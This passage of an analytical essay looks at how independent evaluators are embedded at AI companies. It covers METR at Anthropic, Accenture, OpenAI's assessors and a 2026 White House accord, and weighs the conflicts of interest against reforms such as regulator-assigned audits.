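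On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began doing this with METR, under an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

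METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to the AFP report *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* in The Straits Times. But Anthropic picked METR and could pick a different evaluator next time. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

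Karpf expects the prospect of a job at Anthropic to compromise the evaluators. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and thinks that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Evaluators could also come to favour the company because they work with it, as Moore's agents favoured their clients. The team is also too small, according to Jacob Krell, a security consultant. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

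Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is weaker. Anthropic announced on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that Accenture would evaluate its models and test its safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic picks the evaluator and pays it directly, although Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

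On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture does not seem to meet the second condition. In October Anthropic set out its own criteria, which say evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture could meet these criteria and still want to keep a valuable partner happy.

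OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least shows readers where information is missing.

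Another assessor, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but an assessor has an obvious conflict of interest if the company it assesses might one day buy it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies but demands less. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump. They committed their companies to internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed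 auditor and no single testing method.

Each company therefore picks its own auditor, who reports to its board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves". Gujarat's factories had a similar arrangement before the reform, but the law required their audits.

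Illinois's audit law, SB 315, which Anthropic backed according to The Decoder, improves on the accord in one respect, because a company can't withdraw from a law as it can from a promise. But Gujarat also required audits by law, and they did little good while factories chose and paid their own auditors and nobody rechecked the readings. The Illinois audits will be worth more only if the law handles those points better.

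A stronger system would copy the Gujarat reform by having a regulator assign the evaluators and a second team recheck some of their findings. Rechecks would work well for facts, such as whether a company monitored every internal use of a model or kept a promise to delay a release, but not for a forecast of catastrophe. The signatories of the open letter suggest a partial substitute, embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

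None of these evaluators decides whether the company should be building the model. METR can publish an alarming report about Anthropic, but it can't stop a release. Karpf quotes another critic who says that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The Decoder reports that Amodei also wants a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. With such an agency, the decision would not rest on the leader's judgment alone. Its officials would still need evaluators whom the companies had neither chosen nor paid.
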